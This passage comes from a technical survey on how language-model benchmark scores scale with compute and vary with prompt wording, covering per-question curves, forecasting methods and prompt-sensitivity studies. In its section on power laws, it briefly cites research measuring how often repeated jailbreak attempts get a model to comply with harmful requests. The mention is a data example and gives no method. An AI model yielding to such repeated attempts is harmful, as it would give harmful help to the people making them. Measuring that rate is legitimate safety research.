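Post-training can lower accuracy even when the base model is the same. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared existing models with versions trained to sound warmer. The training was not intended to change what the models knew, but the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge.

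A different prompt can help show whether a model still has such an ability. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* examines problems on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with 70 billion or more, sometimes by over 50 points. As its title indicates, limiting the length of the answers could reverse the order. If a large model solves a problem once it has to be brief, it already had the ability, and its usual way of answering interfered. Part of any such gap may still be luck, because selecting problems on which small models did better will also pick out some on which they did better by chance.

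A real loss of ability is the hardest of the four to establish. The best candidates are the correctly labeled questions that BERT-MINI almost always got right and BERT-LARGE almost always got wrong. Many training runs rule out luck, and both sizes had the same kind of fine-tuning. But the small model may have got even these questions right for a bad reason. A model that predicts that one sentence follows from another whenever they share many words will get some questions right by accident, and a model that no longer uses this rule can get those questions wrong.

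A decline across many related questions is better evidence of lost ability than a decline on one. In Cacioli's data, Llama 3.1 got worse on more physics questions than it improved on, but made net gains in law, psychology and economics. Qwen 3 had a net loss in law and net gains in the other three subjects. These differences between subjects are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but they could come from post-training rather than missing knowledge.

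Some losses are also avoidable or temporary. Cacioli cites a 2024 method that adds a small trained component to a new version to keep it compatible with the old one. It reduced negative flips, where the new version gets wrong a question the old one got right, by up to 40%. In *On the Limits of Scale*, accuracy both rose and fell as models grew in 87% of the combinations of model family and subtask that had a loss at some size, so when one larger model starts getting a question wrong, the next may get it right again.

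## How varied questions add up to a smooth average

A benchmark score can rise smoothly even when a model's success on each question changes abruptly, and even when larger models do worse on some questions, as long as these changes happen at different scales for different questions. Pretraining loss, which is an average over tokens instead of questions, can fall smoothly in the same way.

### Steep curves, straight average

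Let x be the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and suppose the success rate on question i is

sᵢ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(x − mᵢ)))

This is an S-shaped curve, and at its midpoint mᵢ the model gets the question right half the time. The success rate rises from 12% at half an order of magnitude below the midpoint to 88% at half an order of magnitude above it, so a tenfold increase in compute can take a model from usually failing a question to usually solving it.

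Now suppose a benchmark has many such questions, with midpoints spread evenly from 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOPs. The average score is the integral of the curve over all midpoints, divided by the width of the range:

A(x) = (1/5) ∫ 1 / (1 + e^(−4(x − m))) dm, from m = 20 to m = 25

= (1/20) × ln[(1 + e^(4(x − 20))) / (1 + e^(4(x − 25)))]

The table compares this average with the curve for one question in the middle of the range. The last column gives the average if performance on a tenth of the questions declines with scale.

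| Compute (FLOPs) | One question, midpoint 10^22.5 | Average of all questions | Average if a tenth decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.0% | 3.5% | 12.8% |
| 10²¹ | 0.2% | 20.1% | 26.1% |
| 10²² | 11.9% | 40.0% | 42.0% |
| 10²³ | 88.1% | 60.0% | 58.0% |
| 10²⁴ | 99.8% | 79.9% | 73.9% |
| 10²⁵ | 100.0% | 96.5% | 87.2% |

Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOPs, the average gains almost exactly 20 points with every tenfold increase in compute, because each increase takes the model past the midpoints of another fifth of the questions.

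More generally, if f(m) is the density of midpoints and s′ is the slope of a single question's curve, the slope of the average is

A′(x) = ∫ f(m) s′(x − m) dm

The slope of the average therefore depends mostly on how many questions have midpoints near the current scale, and very little on how steep each question's curve is. If every question jumped from 0% to 100% at its midpoint, the average at 10²¹ FLOPs would be 20.0% instead of 20.1%.

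The number of questions matters less than the spread of their midpoints. Even with only five questions, with midpoints a factor of ten apart, the slope of the average in the middle of the range stays between 17 and 23 points per tenfold increase in compute. But if a thousand questions all had midpoints close to 10²³ FLOPs, their average would jump just as a single question does, which is one way a benchmark score can show emergence.

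For the last column, suppose that success on a tenth of the questions falls from nearly 100% to nearly 0%, along the mirror image of the rising curve, with midpoints spread over the same range. The average becomes

0.9A + 0.1(1 − A) = 0.1 + 0.8A

The average still rises by 16 points per tenfold increase in compute. If a share d of the questions declines in this way, the slope is multiplied by 1 − 2d, so the average falls only if more than half of the questions decline.

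Even if all the declining questions had the same midpoint, 10^22.5 FLOPs, the average would keep rising there, because the rising questions would add 18 points per tenfold increase in compute and the declining ones would subtract 10. The BERT experiments showed that declining questions exist, and a smoothly rising average is not evidence against them.

### Different questions with the same average

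Very different benchmarks can have the same average curve. All three in this table average 0.1 + 0.8A at every level of compute.

| Benchmark | Questions |
|---|---|
| First | 90% rise steeply and 10% fall steeply, as above |
| Second | 80% rise steeply, 10% are always right and 10% are always wrong |
| Third | Every question rises slowly along the curve 0.1 + 0.8A |

A researcher who saw only the averages would fit the same scaling law to all three benchmarks and make equally good forecasts. From 10²² to 10²³ FLOPs, each average rises by 16 points. On the first benchmark, questions that improve add 18 points to the average and questions that get worse subtract 2. On the second, no question gets worse, and on the third, no question changes abruptly.

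At 10^22.5 FLOPs, the model's average success rate is 50% on all three benchmarks, but the results differ when it attempts each question twice. On the third benchmark, the model has an even chance on every question, so at least one of two independent attempts succeeds 75% of the time. On the first and second, it almost always solves some questions and almost always fails others, so a second attempt adds little and the chance of at least one success is 55% and 54%, respectively.

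Sampling repeated answers from models of one size does little to distinguish the first benchmark from the second. A question whose success rate falls as models get larger can have the same success rate at that size as one whose rate rises, so a researcher has to test the same questions on models of several sizes.

### Many exponential curves, one power law

Averaging can also change the mathematical form of a curve. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. The probability that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. If a benchmark's problems have values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average probability of failure is

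∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1), from p = 0 to p = 1

For large k this is a power law with an exponent of −1.

| Attempts | Failure rate if p = 0.5 | Failure rate if p = 0.1 | Failure rate if p = 0.01 | Average over evenly spread p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 100 | about 0 | 0.003% | 37% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.004% | 0.10% |

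Doubling the number of attempts squares the failure rate on a single problem but only about halves the average failure rate across problems. After k attempts, most of the problems still unsolved have a success rate below roughly 1/k per attempt, and about 1/k of all problems are that hard. The average falls slowly because the remaining failures come from harder and harder problems.

If every problem had the same success rate, the average failure rate would fall exponentially too. A model with a 50% success rate on one attempt would then fail 0.1% of the problems after ten attempts, instead of 9.1%.

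Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this argument to explain a puzzle. Two research teams had found in 2024 that the negative logarithm of the average success rate often follows a power law in the number of attempts:

−log(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ a × k^(−b)

When failures are rare, the left side nearly equals the average failure rate. One team had measured success at solving mathematics problems, and the other how often repeated jailbreak attempts got a model to comply with a harmful request.

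Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed on the original data that the curve for each single problem or request was exponential. They then proved which distributions of success rates turn such curves into a power law. If the density of problems near p = 0 is approximately

C × p^(b − 1)

then, for large k, the negative logarithm of the average success rate is approximately C × Γ(b) × k^(−b), where Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b. Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so a power law with exponent b implies this density near zero. Evenly spread success rates are the case b = 1.

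The mathematics data covered 128 problems from MATH and seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The fitted b rose with model size, from 0.194 at 70 million parameters to 0.370 at 12 billion. Every value of b is below 1, so the density increases toward p = 0, which means there are many problems that the models almost never solve. On the fitted curve for the largest model, the average success rate is about 1.6% with one attempt and 47% with 100 attempts.

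In an exception that supports this explanation, the jailbreaking curve for one small Llama 3 model fell faster than any power law. The attackers had succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no large group of nearly impossible requests to slow the average's decline.

A real benchmark can follow such a power law only over a limited range. With 128 problems, the average failure rate after enough attempts depends almost entirely on the problem with the lowest success rate, and so falls exponentially. If the model can never solve some problems, the failure rate levels off instead.

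The explanation also provides a way to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates of individual problems and calculate the average from it, instead of extending the average curve. A problem with no successes in 1,000 attempts may still have a success rate of 0.0005, so the method uses the number of such problems to estimate the distribution near zero. On artificial data with a known exponent, its relative error was about a tenth that of the usual curve fit. On the real data, the two methods mostly agreed when they used every available attempt. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) later replaced the approximate fitting step with an exact likelihood formula that applies directly to the number of successes on each problem.

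These results concern repeated attempts by a finished model, not larger training runs. Schaeffer and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining loss may also be a sum of many terms that shrink at different rates. The slowest power law would then dominate at large scale, which would justify leaving the smallest models out of a fit.

### Loss as an average over skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a more detailed account of how smooth loss curves could arise. They assume that predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. They also assume that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, and that it learns the quanta that are useful most often first.

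In the simplest version, each token depends on one quantum. Learning that quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from L_high to L_low, and the k-th most common quantum is needed for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A model that has learned the first n quanta still has the high loss on all tokens that need a later one. The combined share of those tokens is proportional to n^(−α), so

L − L_low ∝ n^(−α)

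The average loss is therefore a power law in the number of quanta learned, n, although the loss on any one token changes in a single step. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the loss follows the same power law in model size. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, the exponent for data is α/(α + 1), because rare quanta need much more text.

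Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 bits was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. These drops came at different points, and the average loss fell smoothly. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the task was built to satisfy the model's assumptions.

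Real text fits less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. For the six smaller models, the average loss fell as a power law in parameters with an exponent of 0.083. At that rate, ten times as many parameters lower the loss by about 17%. The most common loss on a single token was close to zero, but such tokens contributed little to the average, which came mostly from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits. A model can therefore learn to predict many more easy tokens almost perfectly without lowering its average loss much.

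Loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, as the theory predicts, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta, but acknowledge that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run per size, so some of the sudden drops may be noise.

They tried to measure the frequencies of the quanta directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the smallest model's parameters in training. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory predicts −1.08 from the loss curve. The measured exponent is uncertain by at least 0.2, so the result fits the theory but also many alternatives.

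The predicted exponents are a more serious problem. The quanta model predicts an exponent of α for parameters and a smaller one, α/(α + 1), for data, so loss should fall more slowly with data than with parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite, and the two corrected Chinchilla exponents are nearly equal. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quanta model with a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. The Domino model gives equal exponents for parameters and training steps, which seems closer to published results, though the paper does not present it as a full description of scaling. The order of learning may also depend on more than frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrower skill.

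The weaker claim that a smooth loss can hide abrupt changes does not depend on the quanta model. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) separated changes in loss during training into components and grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways. In both arithmetic and English text, they found groups that improved suddenly, though the overall curve did not show it.

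Performance on a task can get worse even while the loss improves. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracks a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a task where it must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Between training steps 1,000 and 10,000, the model's loss on a fixed sample of text fell at every measured checkpoint, from 3.734 to 2.677, while its accuracy on the task fell below chance and then recovered.

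### Which tokens improve

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, followed individual tokens through the training of OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They sorted about 100,000 tokens from books by whether their perplexity was falling, rising or no longer changing. About 60% of the tokens fitted one of these categories, and the rest fluctuated too much to fit any.

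At a given overall perplexity, models of every size were improving most on a similar subset of tokens. The tokens that had stopped improving were mainly punctuation, function words such as prepositions, and the later parts of words that the tokenizer had split. Tokens that had stopped improving early in the training of the 1.3-billion-parameter model had also stopped in larger models, but many that had stopped in the largest model were still improving in smaller ones. Larger models thus seem to learn what smaller models learn and then continue with other tokens.

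Some tokens became harder to predict during training. Xia and colleagues selected tokens whose perplexity rose after the first tenth of the 1.3-billion-parameter model's training. In larger models, the perplexity of these tokens first rose and then fell. The researchers found no grammatical pattern that explained which tokens behaved this way. The average loss fell throughout because improvements on other tokens outweighed these increases.

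Xia and colleagues also looked for whole passages that larger models predict less well, but these were surprisingly hard to find. When they replaced 20% to 100% of the tokens in ordinary text with random ones, larger models still had lower perplexity, even on completely random text. Larger models also gave higher probabilities to the wrong answers in multiple-choice tests.

They finally succeeded by generating text from the difference between two models. At each position, they subtracted the probabilities of a model with 30 billion parameters from those of one with 125 million, and chose among the tokens to which the small model gave a higher probability. The results were grammatical but often odd, such as "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great." Perplexity on these passages rose with model size, including at sizes not used to generate them, and the same happened with another model family.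 Early in training, all the models got better at predicting such text. The larger models later got worse at it, but the smallest did not.

Xia and colleagues found that average accuracy on 74 BIG-Bench tasks followed nearly the same curve against perplexity for every model size, although results on individual tasks fluctuated much more. Loss is most informative about ability when models are trained on the same data, as all of these were.

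### Forecasting groups of similar questions

If questions on the same benchmark scale differently, one formula may fit their average badly. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, therefore divide a benchmark into groups of questions that scale alike and forecast each group separately. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the success rate of several small models on every question, using 100 random answers per model. The results form a list for each question, such as 0.02, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40.
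2. Group questions with similar lists, with at least ten questions in each group.
3. Fit a curve to each group's average, discard groups without a clear upward trend, and extend the remaining curves to the large model.
4. Convert the forecast for these predictable questions into a forecast for the whole benchmark.

The curve for a group is

y(C) = g + (1 − g) × e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

Here g is the score from guessing, a and b set how the score rises with compute, and c allows for a maximum below 100%. Xu and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the loss on correct answers follows a power law with a floor. The probability of a correct answer is e^(−L), where L is the loss on that answer.

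The derivation works only for questions of similar difficulty, because averaging e^(−L) across questions gives a different result from putting the average loss into e^(−L). If two questions both have a loss of 2, the model's average probability of a correct answer is 14%. If one has a loss of 0.1 and the other 3.9, the average loss is still 2, but the average probability is 46%. Grouping questions of similar difficulty keeps this difference small.

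In the last step, Xu and colleagues use a smooth, rising curve to estimate the score on all questions from the score on the predictable ones. They fit the curve to results from their small models and one existing large model, Qwen2-72B. The predictable questions made up 94% of MMLU-Pro, 77% of MATH and 53% of BBH, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks.

They tested the method on a model with 70 billion parameters, using eight smaller models of 122 million to 12 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model took about 27 times as much training compute as the largest of the eight. The table gives absolute errors in percentage points over eight benchmarks.

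| Method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of similar questions | 1.55 | 2.68 |
| Groups, without Qwen2-72B | 2.65 | 4.98 |
| Direct prediction from compute | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Prediction from small models' success rates | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| Power law with several segments | 5.17 | 13.05 |
| Two-stage prediction from loss | 5.29 | 9.39 |

The second row is the fairest test for a developer who wants to build a model stronger than any existing one. Qwen2-72B was about as capable as the target model, scoring 88.63% on GSM8K to the target's 88.55%, and 56.93% on MMLU-Pro to the target's 57.28%. Including it gave the method data on how the predictable questions relate to the whole benchmark at almost exactly the level being forecast. Without that data, the method's advantage over direct prediction shrinks to less than half a point.

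Even the lower error may be somewhat optimistic. Xu and colleagues also tested other settings on the same 70-billion-parameter model. The average error was 2.51 points with an ordinary version of their grouping algorithm, and 2.61 when they kept groups without a clear upward trend. The method has several such settings, and only forecasts for new models can show how well the chosen ones carry over.

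Forecasts were less accurate when the target model differed more from the small models. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, the average error was 3.11 points and the largest was 8.11, though direct prediction had a larger average error. For the 70-billion-parameter model after further training on higher-quality data, the average error was 2.18 points, and the error on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, was 4.76 points.

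The method has a more basic weakness with the hardest questions. If all the small models fail a question in every attempt, its list contains only zeros, which can't be used to predict when a larger model will start to succeed. Xu and colleagues leave these questions out of the groups and rely on the last step to account for them. That step assumes that scores on the remaining questions rise in a regular relation to scores on the predictable ones. The assumption could fail if many hard questions became solvable at about the same scale, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

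The same problem affects questions on which performance declines with scale, because the method discards groups that do not improve. It can forecast the benchmark score accurately without identifying which questions the larger model will get wrong after smaller models got them right. Even for the predictable groups, its forecasts are averages over ten or more questions. Forecasting a single answer requires a model of each question, such as the item response models used in educational testing.

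## How scores change with the wording of the instruction

A model's success on a question also depends on the prompt, the text containing the question and instructions. Changing the instructions can change the task, for example from translating a sentence to correcting its grammar, and scale helps more with some tasks than with others. Rewording or reformatting the prompt without changing the task should not affect the answer, but often does.

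### Gains from scale on different tasks

In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks with written instructions. They trained models of several sizes, up to 11 billion parameters, on 757 of the tasks and tested them on 119 others in English. The average score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of parameters was multiplied by a given factor. Training on more kinds of tasks could partly make up for having fewer parameters. A smaller model trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, close to the 48.4 of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on only 128 tasks.

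Wang and colleagues published task-by-task results for only one model size, so readers cannot tell from their smooth average how the gains from scale were spread across tasks. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) shows this spread by comparing Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, with the best result from models of up to 7.1 billion. Gopher did no better than the smaller models on 16 tasks, 10.5% of the total. On a test of recognizing figures of speech, it scored more than four times as high. Gains were modest on some mathematical and logical tasks, and on common-sense tasks, where the smaller models already did well.

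The instruction can change how performance varies with model size, even when the texts to classify stay the same. *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023) includes unnatural instructions, such as labeling a favorable film review "negative". Larger models generally followed natural and neutral instructions better, but on unnatural ones the trend with size differed between model families, and two families did significantly worse than guessing.

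### Spread and ranking

For prompts that set the same task, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, define a model's spread as

spread = highest score − lowest score

over a set of equivalent prompts. A large spread does not have to change which model ranks first. If a new prompt lowers every model's score by 12 points, each has a spread of at least 12 but the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes when a prompt affects some models more than others, as in this invented example.

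| | "Give the letter of the correct option." | "Which option is correct?" | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 72% | 60% | 66% | 12 points |
| Model Y | 66% | 64% | 65% | 2 points |

Model X leads by 6 points under one prompt and trails by 4 under the other.

Small score differences between prompts can also reorder models whose scores are close together. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, tested 15 models with three prompts. On one measure of text similarity, the average score was 0.028 higher with the most specific prompt than with the most generic one, while the best and worst models differed by 0.121. Some models moved by up to 10 places, because scores in the middle of the ranking were so close that a change of 0.01 to 0.02 was enough to pass several other models. The strongest group of models stayed ahead of the weakest under all three prompts.

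### The first large measurements

Sclar and colleagues changed only the format of the prompt, such as its punctuation, spacing, capitalization and numbering. They tested six models on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats per task and the same solved examples in every format. The median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, but several tasks had spreads of more than 70 points. Across 320 formats, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 had a spread of 88 points on one task. In a task with four categories, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the colons had pushed the model toward wrong categories.

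The spread between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of prompts tested, so it is hard to compare across studies that used different numbers of prompts. If scores under different prompts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected spread is about 9 points with 10 prompts and 15 with 100.

A good format for one model was often a poor one for another. Sclar and colleagues compared the 13-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2. When one version led by at least 2 points, switching both to another format gave the other version a lead of at least 2 points 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals. Comparing models under one format can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a model more than five times larger is better at a task.

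Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, studied the wording of the instruction instead. They used GPT-3.5 to generate paraphrases and checked them by hand, which left an average of 240 per task for simple word problems and 175 for harder reasoning tasks. The whole study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test items. To measure how well the rankings under different prompts agreed, they used Kendall's W:

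W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of prompts, n is the number of models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks over all prompts, and R̄ is the average of these sums. W is 1 if every prompt gives the same ranking. In the example with models X and Y, both rank sums are 3, so W is 0.

W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the ten word tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on the fifteen reasoning tasks. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases gave mostly opposite rankings. This is weaker evidence than the values of W, which use all the prompts, because 175 paraphrases form more than 15,000 pairs and each score came from only 100 questions.

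### How much of the spread comes from grading

Mizrahi and colleagues graded the reasoning tasks by exact match, so a correct answer in an unexpected form counted as wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of grading causes much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each, and scored the responses both conventionally and with a language model that judged whether each response meant the same as the accepted answer.

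On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model grader, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average rank correlation between prompts for the four open models in the study rose from 0.30 with conventional scoring to 0.92 with the model grader. On GPQA it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the ranking still depended considerably on the prompt.

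On the multiple-choice tests, however, Hua and colleagues changed both the scoring method and the form of the answer. Conventional scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options, while the model grader scored a written response, so the difference may come partly from how the model gave its answer. On MATH, where both methods graded written answers, a program that recognized equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings as stable as the model grader's, with correlations of about 0.96 for both. A careful answer-matching program can therefore also solve much of the problem.

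The results of Sclar and colleagues also suggest that grading explains only part of the effect. Changing a single element of the format moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when they strictly matched the answer's opening text, and in 11% of cases when they compared the probabilities of the valid answers. The second method does not require the model to write in any particular form.

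The wording of a model grader's own prompt can also affect results. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge with a second grader, but *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the grader's instructions. Model rankings changed in 43% of comparisons between prompts when graders judged the correctness of answers on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, but never changed on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Each ranking used only 100 examples per task, so some of the changes may involve nearly tied models.

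### Stable averages and changing answers

An average score can stay almost constant across prompts while the model gets different questions right. Hua and colleagues had people grade the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under 12 prompts. For 73% of the questions, the grade was the same under all 12. That share ranged from 52% on GPQA to 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. On the remaining 27%, the model was right under some prompts and wrong under others.

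*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4.1. On one test, the model scored 76.3% with the original wording and an average of 73.7% over paraphrases. It answered 85.7% of the questions correctly under at least one paraphrase but 58.5% under all of them, so again about 27% of questions had mixed results.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured this effect by splitting the variance of right and wrong answers into two parts:

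total variance = variance between questions + variance within questions

If a model answers a question correctly with a fraction s of the prompts, the variance within that question is s(1 − s). This is 0 for a question the model always or never solves, and 0.25 for one it solves with half of the prompts. The average of this variance over questions was about half of the total variance for most of the open models tested and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits on the effect of the prompt, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and could not separate its effect from randomness in the answers.

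The best wording differs from question to question, so finding one good wording does not solve the problem. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that a single prompt was rarely the best or worst for every question. The match between a particular wording and a particular question accounted for 54% of the variability on individual questions.

### Whether larger models have a smaller spread

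Romanou and colleagues tested several sizes from two model families on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average difference in percentage points between the best and worst scores for three kinds of changes. Word-level changes include typos and split words. Padding adds characters such as spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the prompt.

| Model | Paraphrases | Word-level changes | Padding |
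|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | 1.2 | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 0.6 | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.2 | 9.4 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 2.4 | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 9.3 | 1.6 |

Romanou and colleagues stress that scale does not remove the sensitivity, and the table supports this. But in each family, the largest model had a smaller spread than the smallest for all three kinds of changes. The difference was slight for word-level changes, which lowered even Claude Opus 4.5's score by several points. Paraphrases did little harm to models other than GPT-5, possibly because the language model that wrote them made the questions more standard.

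Other studies disagree about the effect of size:

- In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), rewording the prompt improved the median score of Llama 3 by up to 5.5% with 8 billion parameters and up to 2.8% with 70 billion.
- Sadrieh cites a 2024 study of Llama 2 chat models in which the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 with 7 billion parameters to 0.156 with 70 billion, even as the average score improved.
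- *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. The variation between formats fell from 7.1 to 2.6 points in the larger Qwen model but rose from 3.9 to 5.9 in the larger Gemma model.
- *Promptception* (2025), also on models that process images, found high sensitivity with 1 billion parameters but similar levels with 8 and 38 billion.

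Part of the disagreement may come from how high the scores are. A model with an average of 95% can gain at most 5 points from a better prompt, while one with an average of 50% has plenty of room to move in either direction. Scale can therefore narrow the spread on an easy test just by bringing scores close to 100%, and widen it on a hard test by raising scores from near the minimum under some prompts before others.

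Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how combinations of words, such as "green" and "hand" in "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, affected the probability of the correct answer, and how much these effects changed with the prompt. Across 50 open models, the effects changed less in larger models and in instruction-tuned models. However, most of the important effects changed substantially even when the model's answer did not, so smaller changes in these effects do not guarantee a smaller spread in scores.

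The evidence on instruction tuning is also mixed. Sclar and colleagues still found large spreads in tuned models, and Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that post-training reduced sensitivity to wording without eliminating it. Sadrieh found that training on several paraphrases of each instruction raised average accuracy but did not reliably make answers to individual questions more consistent. One reason may be that different paraphrases can push the same parameter in opposite directions, which happened for 57% of the parameters. When Sadrieh trained all of a model's parameters, methods that resolved these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variance on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy.

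### Reasoning models and open-ended tasks

Reasoning before answering seems to raise a model's accuracy more than it reduces its sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning in tests by Romanou and colleagues, typos, missing words and extra spaces lowered its score by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without the reasoning. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), written reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on 100 GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%, but typos still lowered it to 70%.

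Simple rewording had little measured effect on models trained to reason in two small tests. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found only modest changes in accuracy when a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved MATH problems under five paraphrased system prompts. *ReasonIF* (2025) compared two ways of telling three reasoning models how to format their reasoning and found no significant difference in how well the models complied. Two or five prompts are too few to estimate the worst case.

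Wording has a clearer effect on open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to imagine a creature from another planet and scores how much the creature differs from life on Earth. Across six wordings of the request, Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Claude scored higher than GPT-6 Astra under four wordings and lower under two. The task has no accepted answer, so rigid answer matching cannot explain these differences, but the models that grade the creatures may contribute to them.

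### Scaling curves under one prompt

A scaling curve fitted to scores under one prompt describes performance under that prompt. In an extreme example of how much the prompt can matter, Mizrahi and colleagues asked two sizes of Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned Google model, for a word without a given letter.

| Instruction | 780 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a word that excludes the letter…" | 54% | 19% |
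| "Write a word that lacks the letter…" | 12% | 81% |

The larger model scores 35 points lower than the smaller one under one wording, which looks like inverse scaling, but 69 points higher under the other. The accuracies are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the test had one question for each letter of the alphabet. The standard error of each score could then be as large as 10 points, which is too small to explain the reversal.

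Prompts can also change how steep a curve is. The next table gives invented scores for one family of models under two prompts.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 40% | 28% | 34% | 40% |
| 10²² | 50% | 44% | 47% | 50% |
| 10²³ | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10²⁴ | 70% | 76% | 73% | 76% |

A line through the first three scores for prompt A correctly predicts its score of 70% at 10²⁴ FLOPs, but prompt B scores 76% there. The average of the two prompts' scores also follows a straight line, with a slope halfway between theirs. The better prompt's score does not, because it rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute until prompt B overtakes prompt A, and by 16 points after that. A developer who picks the best prompt for each model and extends the trend from the first three models would therefore forecast 70% instead of 76%.

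The average score across prompts shows how well a model does with a typical prompt, and the maximum shows how well it can do when a developer searches for a good one. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average for evaluating a new model and the maximum for choosing a model for one application. The two can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, two models reached 74% with their best prompts but averaged 17% and 15%.

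If models begin to solve a task at different scales under different wordings, averaging over prompts can also smooth out a sharp rise, as averaging over questions does. The scale at which a benchmark score appears to jump can therefore depend on the prompt. Lourie and colleagues similarly found that small changes in the test setup can alter a task's trend.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* uses this dependence to improve forecasts. It fits accuracy as a function of both compute and the amount of help the model receives, then predicts accuracy without help. With hints, small models solve some problems they would otherwise always fail, so their scores show a trend. Across the tested model families and benchmarks, the median error in predicting the largest model's accuracy was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for an ordinary scaling law. In one family, the method predicted accuracy at 10²³ FLOPs to within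 3 points using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs.

### Error bars with several prompts

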